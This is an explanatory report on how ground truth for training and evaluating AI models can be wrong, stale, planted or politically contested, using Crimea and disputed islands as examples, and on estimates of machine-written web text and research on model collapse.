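# Training and evaluating AI models when the ground truth is contested

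## What is ground truth in machine learning, and how can it be contested?

In machine learning, ground truth is the record that developers treat as correct when they train, test or reward a model. For a system that looks for tumours, the record may be a set of scans on which radiologists have marked the diseased tissue. For a chatbot, it includes web pages, exam answers and people's opinions on how replies compare. The term comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites, where researchers have used it since the 1960s for measurements taken on the ground to check what an image seems to show. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe its spread into computer science, psychology and economics, and a looser sense that covers any data people consider reliable enough to calibrate a model against.

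In that looser sense, a thermometer reading and a stranger's opinion can both serve as ground truth, and a training program handles them the same way. A model can therefore match its ground truth perfectly and still mislead its users if that record is false or if two governments dispute what it should contain.

### Where a record of truth enters a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that produces text one fragment at a time. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building one. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each point in a passage, the model uses only the preceding text to assign a probability to every possible next fragment. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next fragment more probable. In symbols, training minimises the average of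 −log *p*(next fragment | preceding text) over the corpus.

That formula does not refer to truth, so at this stage the text is the ground truth, whatever its author knew or wanted. Suppose "Crimea is part of" is followed by "Ukraine" in 70 documents out of 100 and by "Russia" in the other 30, and the preceding text gives no hint of which is coming. A model then minimises the formula by giving "Ukraine" a probability of 70% and "Russia" 30%. Usually the preceding text does contain hints. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), an archive of 118 million state media articles, contains Russian coverage of a vote for Crimea's "reunification" and Ukrainian coverage of an "illegitimate annexation" from the same weeks of 2014. A model trained on both does best by continuing each article in that article's own terms.

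After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training uses sample answers, preferences and rewards to shape how it answers. Raters might read two replies to the same question and pick the better one. Developers can then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers roughly as the raters would, and use its scores to adjust the first. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can compute the reward by comparing the reply with a known solution. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international report of that name, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, which gives raters' judgements more weight than they once had. Those judgements may come from only a few people. Högberg and colleagues cite a GPT-3 model that Ouyang and colleagues aligned in 2022 with the help of 40 contractors,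 a group Ouyang and colleagues described as "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect. If a rater prefers a reply because it repeats what the rater already believes, the data records agreement with that belief as higher quality.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The key consists of labels, which are the answers or categories that someone has attached to each item. A model's score is the fraction of questions on which its reply matches the key, so it measures knowledge only as far as the key is right. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of factual knowledge used to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it, uses answers from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. For Cape Plaka, a headland in Crimea, the answer is "Ukraine", so a model that replies "Russia" is marked wrong. Developers consult such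 scores when they decide which version of a model to keep, so a fault in a key can influence training even if the key is not in the training data.

### Labels come from choices

A label is often the product of several decisions, even when it looks like a simple observation. For example, a standard practice dataset in machine learning sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its labels derive from an Audubon Society field guide, whose experts did not know whether some of the species were safe to eat. As Högberg and colleagues recount, the dataset labels those species "poisonous", which is a sensible precaution for foragers, but does not record which ones they were. Researchers have since treated the two categories as the truth about mushrooms. A model trained on these labels cannot learn to distinguish species known to be poisonous from those whose safety was unknown.

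Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction and that different choices would have produced a different one. One of their examples is a catalogue of "fresh" impact craters on Mars, in which a crater counted as fresh only if an available image showed the same spot before the impact, so a recent crater without an earlier photograph would not count. The argument is persuasive about categories and about what a dataset leaves out, but it does not follow that all labels are equally good. In a mushroom dataset, grouping the unknown mushrooms with the poisonous ones was a choice, but labelling a deadly species edible would be a mistake whether or not the two groups were merged.

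### Five ways the record can fail

The simplest failure is that the recorded answer is wrong. The answer key of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* placed Mount Ashley, on the island of South Georgia, in the United Kingdom. The paper classifies the case as contested, and Argentina does claim the island, but neither government would give the key's answer, because Britain treats South Georgia as part of a separate British Overseas Territory.

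A record can also be a copy of a model's output. Suppose a developer asks a large model which country each of 10,000 towns is in and uses the answers as labels for a smaller model. The smaller model learns the large one's errors, and the agreement between them then looks like confirmation. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) observes that with synthetic data, which a model produces in place of a person or a measurement, the ground truth is often entirely machine-made, and that people trust it largely because a major technology firm stands behind it. The copied labels may well be accurate, but the developer no longer has an independent check on them. Repeating the process over generations of models can also cause model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity.

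Someone may have planted the record, publishing it to change what readers believe or machines learn. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, includes the question "Is Ukraine part of Russia and not a state?" A campaign promoting a yes answer could publish the same claim on hundreds of sites. A program gathering pretraining text would then collect hundreds of documents, with no sign that they had one author.

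Some records were correct when written but have gone out of date. Until November 2026, reference works rightly listed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as unsolved. On 20 November, the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations concerned with computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. An older answer key that lists the hypothesis as unsolved now marks the correct reply wrong, and many older pages that agree with the key will stay on the web.

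Finally, competent or powerful parties may dispute the record. China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but Wikidata listed it under Vietnam. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* audited its answer key and could fix ordinary errors by correcting the answer. Disputed places had no correct answer to substitute, so the options were to drop the question, as it did with Loaita Cay, or to accept Wikidata's choice with a caveat.

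These failures overlap. A planted claim is often false, and a model may have written the text that a campaign plants. Distinguishing the failures is still useful because they need different fixes. For example, a date stamp helps with stale answers but not with territorial claims.

### Crimea: one label for two questions

In February and March 2014, Russian forces took control of Crimea, which had been under Ukrainian administration, and on 18 March Russia signed a treaty to annex it. The question "Which country is Crimea in?" can have more than one answer because it combines a question of fact, who administers the peninsula, with a question of law, which country it belongs to.

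There is very little disagreement on the first. When Ukraine brought a case against Russia over human rights in Crimea before the European Court of Human Rights, both governments accepted that Russia had exercised jurisdiction there after 18 March 2014, according to the court's press release *Complaints brought by Ukraine against Russia concerning a pattern of human-rights violations* (2021). They disagreed about the legal basis. Ukraine said Russia had effective control of Ukrainian territory, while Russia said that Crimea had become Russian and that the court should not examine sovereignty. The court declined to rule on whether the annexation was lawful.

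Governments that reject Russia's title to Crimea openly acknowledge that Russia controls it. The UN General Assembly, in *Situation of human rights in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* (2024), condemned Russia's occupation of "part of the territory of Ukraine", Crimea included, and reaffirmed that it did not recognise the annexation. An occupation is control without title, so calling it one acknowledges Russia's control while denying its title. The British statement to the UN in November 2026, which Newsroom America's *'Crimea is Ukraine': UK Backs UN Resolution on Rights Under Russian Occupation* (2026) reproduces in part, likewise said that Crimea is Ukraine and that Russia, as the occupying power, is responsible for the civilians "under its control".

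International law has rules on who holds title to Crimea, and in March 2014 the UN General Assembly called on states not to recognise any change in its status. But the answer depends on which rules and whose authority one accepts, and satellite images can't settle that. Counting the governments on each side is an imperfect way to decide. A 2025 General Assembly resolution passed by 79 votes to 16 with 73 abstentions, but states were voting on a long human rights text, so an abstention reveals little about a government's view of the border.

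A dataset with a single "country" column can record only one answer for Crimea. Natural Earth's *Admin 0*, part of a free collection of map data, draws boundaries by default according to who controls the territory, which puts Crimea in Russia. The Wikidata entry for Cape Plaka, in Crimea, follows recognised title, which puts the cape in Ukraine. Each answer is defensible under its own rule, but without those rules the two look like a contradiction, and a model that agrees with one will fail a test based on the other. Mapmakers faced the same problem in 2014, even though they did not disagree about where the Russian troops were. National Geographic (2014) reported that the National Geographic Society's policy was to map the situation on the ground, while the US State Department had "no plans to change U.S. government maps".

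The rule used to assign a label is often lost when the label is reused in another dataset. Natural Earth's *Disputed boundaries policy* explains that its maps have offered alternative boundaries for different national points of view since December 2021, but Heiss (2025) found ready-made versions only at the highest resolution. The coarser maps show Crimea as part of Russia. OpenAQ, a database of air-quality measurements, gives every monitoring station a country label from Natural Earth. OpenAQ's *Country data disclaimer* warns that the label implies no endorsement of any border, but a developer who downloads the measurements for training may never read it. Separate columns for "administered by" and "recognised as part of" would distinguish administration from recognition, provided that the second also specified who recognises the claim.

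### When people disagree and when the evidence is divided

The Crimean case also contains a different kind of dispute, over a question of fact. Russia denied that it had controlled the peninsula between 27 February and 18 March 2014, but the evidence was not evenly balanced, and the court found it sufficient to answer the question. Russian troop numbers had grown from about 10,000 in late January to about 20,000 in mid-March without Ukraine's consent, and President Putin had acknowledged on television that Russia had disarmed Ukrainian units.

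A disputed fact, then, is a factual claim on which substantial groups or authorities disagree, whether or not the evidence is divided. An uncertain fact is one that the evidence leaves open, and it may have no political side at all. Nobody campaigns over the mushrooms of unknown edibility. Examples exist for every combination:

| | The evidence settles it | The evidence leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
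| **Substantial groups disagree** | Do human emissions warm the climate? | Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? |
| **No organised disagreement** | Is 97 a prime number? | Is an untested mushroom edible? |

The right label differs from cell to cell. On climate, a developer can defend a plain "yes" even though millions of people would object. For the untested mushroom, the accurate label is "unknown" or a probability, and a confident answer would be an error even if every rater agreed on it. The level of disagreement among raters is therefore a poor guide to the state of the evidence. Raters may disagree because they are careless or lack expertise, but also, as Högberg and colleagues stress, because the question is ambiguous or has several right answers. The usual practice of taking a majority vote gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous five, which discards information that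 would have helped to tell these situations apart.

### Random and systematic label noise

Whether a majority vote corrects labeling errors depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random label noise has no pattern a model could learn, as when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. Systematic label noise follows a pattern, which might come from a shared false belief or a political leaning.

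Random errors tend to cancel. If three raters each judge correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five raters, the figure is 94%. Random errors in training labels can also cancel. Suppose annotators swap the labels "edible" and "poisonous" at random with probability *r*, and *p* is the true share of edible specimens among mushrooms of a certain appearance. The share labeled "edible" is then *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*. If *r* is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when *p* is, so a model with enough examples still learns which label is correct for most mushrooms of that appearance.

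Suppose the annotators all believe white mushrooms are safe, although some white species are deadly. Adding raters who share this belief won't correct the error, and more data labeled the same way will only increase the model's confidence that white mushrooms are edible. If the same annotators wrote the answer key, the model will get full marks, and its score will give the developer no reason to look further.

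Most of the failures above are systematic. Planted pages favour the claim their author chose, stale pages favour the old answer, and labels copied from a model reproduce that model's tendencies. Contested labels tend to reflect the views of whoever did the labelling. Plain mistakes can be random or systematic, and even random ones do harm when a fact appears in only one document, because there are no other copies to offset the error. In a benchmark, random errors in 5% of the labels limit a perfect model's score to about 95%, but with enough questions they usually have little effect on how models rank. Systematic errors can change the ranking because they give points to models that make the same mistake.

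## How much of the web is machine-written, and is that text less accurate?

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the web, so a model's ground truth now includes text that earlier models wrote. Recent estimates of its share range from a tenth of English-language pages to half of new English-language articles, largely because the studies count different things. It is harder to say whether this text is less accurate than the rest, because the broadest test so far was too small to detect a moderate difference.

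### One page in ten, or one in three

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the English-language pages it sampled from a July 2026 snapshot of the web. The researchers took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots, dating from January 2021 to July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archive is a major source of pretraining text. The researchers ran each page through Open Pangram, a detector that uses statistical differences between human and AI writing to score text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI). They counted any page that scored 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI writing or editing.

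Machine-written pages made up 10% of all pages in the 2026 snapshot and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The overall share is lower because a crawl also collects old pages that are still online, such as a recipe from 2014 that nobody has edited since.

The 35% figure for recent pages is less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these pages aren't a random sample. News stories and blog posts usually have dates, but shop listings often don't. If the 35% held for all recent pages, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of older ones, recent pages would have to make up about 26% of the crawl for the flagged total to reach 10%. If they make up more than that, the share of AI text among them must be below 35%.

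### What the detector gets wrong

The share of flagged pages varied widely by type of website:

| Domain | Flagged, 2021–22 | Flagged, 2026 | Pages sampled, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.0–1.1% | 9.4% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.6–1.0% | 4.6% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.3–0.6% | 1.0% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.2–0.4% | 0.8% | 669 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 show how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI text. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of .com pages from those years, and nearly all of these must be false positives because very little AI text was online before ChatGPT. Pangram's commercial detector flagged far fewer pages from the same period. An error of one percentage point makes little difference to the 9.4% for .com in 2026, but it could account for most of the .edu and .gov figures. The .gov figure represents about five pages.

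The two Pangram detectors agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that Bestvater and colleagues ran through both. But chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90%, because most pages are human-written.

Detectors also miss some AI text. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the commercial detector Pangram in June 2026. Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and caught all 297 that models had written from a basic prompt. When the models had to imitate an author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10% of their output overall and 25% of their scientific writing.

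If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the fraction of them that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the detector flags a share *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all pages, so *p* = (flagged share − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For .com pages in 2026, the true share would be 8.4% if the detector caught every AI page and 11.7% if it caught only 72% of them.

### A larger estimate from the same archive

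Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrected for both kinds of error and reached a much higher figure. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimated false positives by assuming that pages from before 2022 contained almost no AI text, and estimated how much the detectors missed by using text known to come from models. They estimate that 24% of all pages and 33% of English pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

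Part of the gap between 33% and 10% comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues counted a page only if software could extract at least 500 characters of main text from it, which excludes login screens and pages that are mostly menus. They calculate that without this requirement, the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English-language pages. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing Pew's figure, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

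In their correction, Visokay and colleagues also assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no agreed record of which recent pages were written by humans. On pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, possibly because it was reacting to site templates. Its error rate on today's human-written pages is unknown, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or more mistakes. In a pilot on a subsample, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead, and the estimate for the latest pages fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% leaves out this uncertainty.

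A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to provide a separate check on English pages, but it did little better than chance on real web pages, according to the study's model. The estimate therefore relies mainly on Open Pangram. The ranking of top-level domains by share of AI text is more robust than the estimate of the overall share. In every version of the model that allowed for both growth in AI text and a change in the detectors' accuracy, .com had the highest share and .edu and .gov had the lowest.

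### Has the growth levelled off?

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) counted only new websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew 33 monthly samples, from August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a digital library that saves copies of web pages, and took no more than one page from any website. They ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each English page and classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The match with Pew's 35% is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers dated pages from more than three and a half years. Both studies also used Pangram detectors, so they could share the same errors.

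Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest estimate, 49.9% of new articles in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite, an online marketing firm, sampled 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl and included only those with a publication date, at least 100 words and code identifying them as articles. That leaves out product pages and most of the older web. For each quarter, it averaged the results of three detectors. An earlier edition, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used one detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%, and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average. The share is so close to half that changing detectors changed whether most new articles appeared to be machine-written.

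| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
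| Graphite | New English-language articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite also reports that the AI share of new articles has stopped growing. It reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The firm says this is because publishers found that such articles did poorly in search results. This explanation rests on the firm's own research in a field where it sells services.

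By contrast, Visokay and colleagues found that growth had accelerated, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since January 2025. Some growth would be expected, because if half of new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of the whole web will keep rising towards half as old pages disappear. But the rise should slow as the share nears half, unless pages are being replaced faster than before. One possible explanation is that the growth has moved to pages that Graphite does not count. About four-fifths of the increase that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the least-connected domains, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

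All the Common Crawl estimates may undercount human writing. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that some paywalled websites block the crawler, and their articles are presumably written by people.

### Is machine-written text less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become less accurate as the AI share grew. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty annotators recruited through the site Prolific searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, or having insufficient or conflicting evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of its claims that they marked as refuted.

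Months with more AI text had slightly lower error rates (correlation −0.19), the opposite of what we would expect if AI text were making the web less accurate, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.27). In a survey of 303 US adults, by contrast, 75% agreed that they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread. However, the published shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.

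The accuracy result is only weak evidence that AI text is as reliable as human text. With 33 monthly points and the usual 5% significance threshold, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is at least about 0.47 (tanh(2.80/√30)). It would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.16, which is evidence against a strong positive correlation between the monthly figures.

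Even so, a weak monthly correlation is compatible with a substantial difference in accuracy between AI and human pages, because each month's error rate came from so few claims. Fifty annotators with five articles each could make 250 article checks, or about eight a month, covering at most 38 claims. Suppose 10% of claims on human-written pages are false, and 15% on AI-written ones. As the AI share grew from zero to 35%, the true error rate would rise only from 10% to 11.75%. Chance would typically shift each month's measured rate by about five percentage points, so the expected correlation would be about 0.1. The study would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting a correlation that small.

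Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were on average 33% more similar to one another than human-written pages were. They measured similarity with a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Average similarity was also higher in months with a larger share of AI pages, with a correlation of 0.47 (*p* = 0.004). Less variety could affect models trained on web text, but it doesn't necessarily make that text less accurate.

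Checks of individual articles have produced more worrying results on accuracy. Wiki Education, which supports students and academics who edit Wikipedia, ran its participants' work through Pangram. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) reported that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification. They contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. The July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), confirms that text flagged by Pangram is very likely to fail this check.

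A sentence with a bad citation may still be true. The annotators in the Dolezal study could have marked such a sentence as supported if they found evidence elsewhere, so the two results do not contradict each other. Student work on Wikipedia is also a small and unusual part of the web. But bad citations are a problem for anyone who treats citations as a sign of reliability when choosing training data.

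### What a crawl share does not reveal

None of these figures is the share of AI text in a model's training data. Laboratories filter crawls and remove duplicates before training, and *Recycling the Web* (2025) notes that the methods differ between training corpora. A filter that favoured well-connected websites would probably reduce the AI share, which Visokay and colleagues put at 11.6% for the most central domains and 27.5% for the least central. Developers can also add machine-written text deliberately. *Recycling the Web* used a language model to rewrite low-quality pages that filters had discarded, then mixed the results with ordinary web text in equal parts, which improved the trained models' performance. The training data drawn from the August 2026 crawl could therefore have a much lower or much higher share of AI text than the crawl's 24%.

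## Does training on the output of earlier models destroy what a model knows?

Model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity that can build up over generations of models, happens reliably when each model learns only from its predecessor's output. If developers keep the human-written data and add synthetic data to it, the average error usually stays within limits, but the model may still lose rare facts. Perhaps a quarter of web pages contain AI text, so developers need to know how much a model loses under realistic conditions. So far, the experiments that follow models over several generations have used much smaller models than today's leading ones.

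### How copying loses information

The basic mechanism doesn't require a neural network. Suppose the model is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with two parameters, the mean and the variance (a measure of spread). We draw *n* values from a true distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the sample most probable. We then draw *n* new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones and fit again.

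The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample of *n* values always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. The losses multiply, so after *t* generations the average variance is (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* times the original. With 100 values per generation, it falls to 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that keep a large variance pull up the average.

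Statisticians often correct the bias in the variance estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run with this correction, even though its average across runs stays constant. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value.

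The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs from the previous curve's mean by a small random amount and the next generation starts from the new mean. Nothing corrects this drift, and after 100 generations the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from zero (√(1 − 0.37)). *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* concludes that the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the total loss of information.

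Facts disappear in a similar way. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 says that a village has a Roman bridge, and a model reproduces sentences at their frequencies in its training data. If it writes 1,000 sentences, the probability that none of them mentions the bridge is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences would give the bridge a frequency of zero, and no later model in the chain could recover it. A fact found in one sentence in 100 would have only about a 0.004% chance of being missing.

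A formula from Suresh and colleagues gives a statement that occurred once in the original data about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. A statement that occurred ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) that the chain eventually ends with a model that always produces the same word in a given context. The probability that two randomly drawn words differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, as is the bell curve's variance.

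Total collapse may be extremely remote. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the expected number of generations before it happens is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They say that with about a quadrillion fragments of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. But a large corpus does little to protect a rare fact. If only five documents mention the bridge, whether later models know about it depends on those five mentions, however much text there is about other things.

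### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of text. They then had the model write continuations of passages from the collection and trained the next generation on these instead of the human-written text.

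The study measured the damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model assigns to each actual next fragment of text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely fragments. In the study's 2023 preprint, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity on human text rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Later models favoured text to which the original model would have assigned high probability, but also began to produce some text that it would never have produced.

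Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment without human-written prompts, so that no human text could enter through them. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102, and the training text kept only 59% of its rare words. Mixing in fresh human text stopped the decline:

| Human-written share of each generation's data | Perplexity after ten generations | Rare words kept |
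|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

These models kept more rare words than a calculation of sampling losses alone would predict, probably because every generation started from the original OPT-125M, whose parameters still reflected human text. For simpler models, which only count sequences of up to three words, the same calculation matched the results to within three percentage points. After 12 generations without human text, the simpler models' training data had lost about four-fifths of its rare words.

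### Keeping the old data

The *Nature* experiment discarded almost all the human text after one generation. But on the web, new pages join old ones, and laboratories keep their earlier datasets. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this alternative by training each model on the original data and the synthetic data from every earlier generation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating data prevented collapse in their experiments with several kinds of model, including language models and image-generating diffusion models.

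They also analysed linear regression, which fits a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the expected squared error after *t* generations is *t* times the first model's. If the data accumulates, the expected squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's.

The reason is easiest to see in the simplest case, estimating an average. Let *V* be the squared error that one batch of data would typically cause. Under replacement, each generation copies the previous estimate and adds a new random error, so after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100*V*. Under accumulation, the batch added in generation *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the data, so its random error moves the estimate by only 1/*t* as much. The expected squared error is then

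*V*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which approaches π²/6 × *V*, or about 1.64*V*. It does so even though the original human data eventually makes up a negligible share of the total.

*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in fitting Gaussians, estimating smooth distributions and fine-tuning language models. It also tested a compromise in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance then got worse slowly. This setup may be closer to what developers do, since no laboratory has unlimited computing power, but a slow decline is less reassuring than a fixed bound would be.

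The bound also depends on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse if each generation has enough data. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

Even when the error is bounded, it can be much larger than it would have been with only human data. If all 100 batches in the averaging example had come from people, the expected squared error would have been *V*/100. With one human batch and 99 synthetic ones, it is 1.63*V*, more than 160 times as high. The synthetic batches did little damage to the first estimate, but they provided no new information about the quantity being estimated.

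### Why a small synthetic share can still matter

Dohmatob, Feng, Subramonian and Kempe were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They concluded that even a small proportion of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, because some error remains however much data the developer adds, according to the summary in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026). Keisha, Wu and colleagues report in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025) that as little as 1% can be enough.

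Suppose a researcher estimates people's average height from data in which 1% of the records are synthetic and, on average, 7 cm too tall. The synthetic records bias the estimate upward by 0.07 cm, no matter how much data the researcher collects at that ratio. If real heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the sampling error with *n* records is 7/√*n* cm. It falls to 0.07 cm at 10,000 records, and beyond that point more data helps very little. If a quarter of the records were synthetic, the bias would be 1.75 cm, and the sampling error would fall to that level after only 16 records.

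This is compatible with the result on accumulation, because the two make different assumptions:

| | Accumulation | Strong model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| What increases | The number of generations | The amount of data |
| Synthetic share | Rises towards 100% | Stays fixed |
| Errors in synthetic data | New random errors in each generation | A fixed difference from real data |
| Standard of comparison | The first model's error | The error with real data alone |

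The permanent error also depends on treating real and synthetic records alike. A researcher who knew which heights were synthetic could drop them or subtract the 7 cm. A language model may avoid part of the problem if it can tell from a page's wording that a machine wrote it, since it could then learn to predict machine-written pages separately. But this would not help with a false claim that people had copied into their own writing.

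### One graph, two verdicts

In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs of faces together with its own output. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real images had doubled by the fifth round, then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called the result model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. They disagreed because Alemohammad's group counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group counted only error that grows without limit.

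Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many of the papers never stated which one they used, and some changed definitions partway through.

| What counts as collapse | An example |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in error | A chatbot becomes unusable |
| Any rise in error compared with real data | The error rises by 64% and stops |
| An error that grows without limit | After *t* generations, the error is *t* times the first model's |
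| Variety shrinking towards zero | The bell curve narrows to a single point |
| A change in how much additional data helps | Synthetic heights leave an error of 0.07 cm |
| Whole categories vanishing or merging | Generated pictures blend two breeds of dog |
| Rare data vanishing | The Roman bridge drops out of the training text |
| Output unlike anything in the real data | A model describes a bridge that never existed |

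The definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model trained on accumulated data could have a stable average error and still lose the fact about the bridge, because one rare fact barely affects the average. *Collapse or Thrive*, for example, measured test loss, so its finding of stability is weak evidence about whether a model keeps any particular fact.

Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error in models trained on web data will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They expect some rare data to disappear, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Three of the four also worked on *Collapse or Thrive*, so they are not independent judges of the case for accumulation. Still, they are right that the most dramatic results came from experiments that discarded the human data.

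### How much outside information is enough?

Some recent results suggest that a tiny amount of real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studied exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. When such a model trains only on its own output, maximum likelihood leads to collapse. In several cases, adding a single real data point in each generation prevented this, however many synthetic points were used. *Physical Review Letters* has since published the work, according to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026).

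Preventing collapse in this sense doesn't make a model accurate. One of the preprint's examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of emails that arrive in an hour. Suppose the true average is four, and each generation trains on one real count and a million synthetic ones. By the preprint's formula, the model's average will eventually fluctuate around four with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Averaging two real counts, with no synthetic data, would be just as accurate. The fluctuations would take on the order of a million generations to develop fully, because the average of such a large sample changes little from one generation to the next.

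The university's announcement says that one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases", but the preprint says that the effect depends on the model and on the source of the outside data. It also says that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from those it analyses. Tests on them are still to come.

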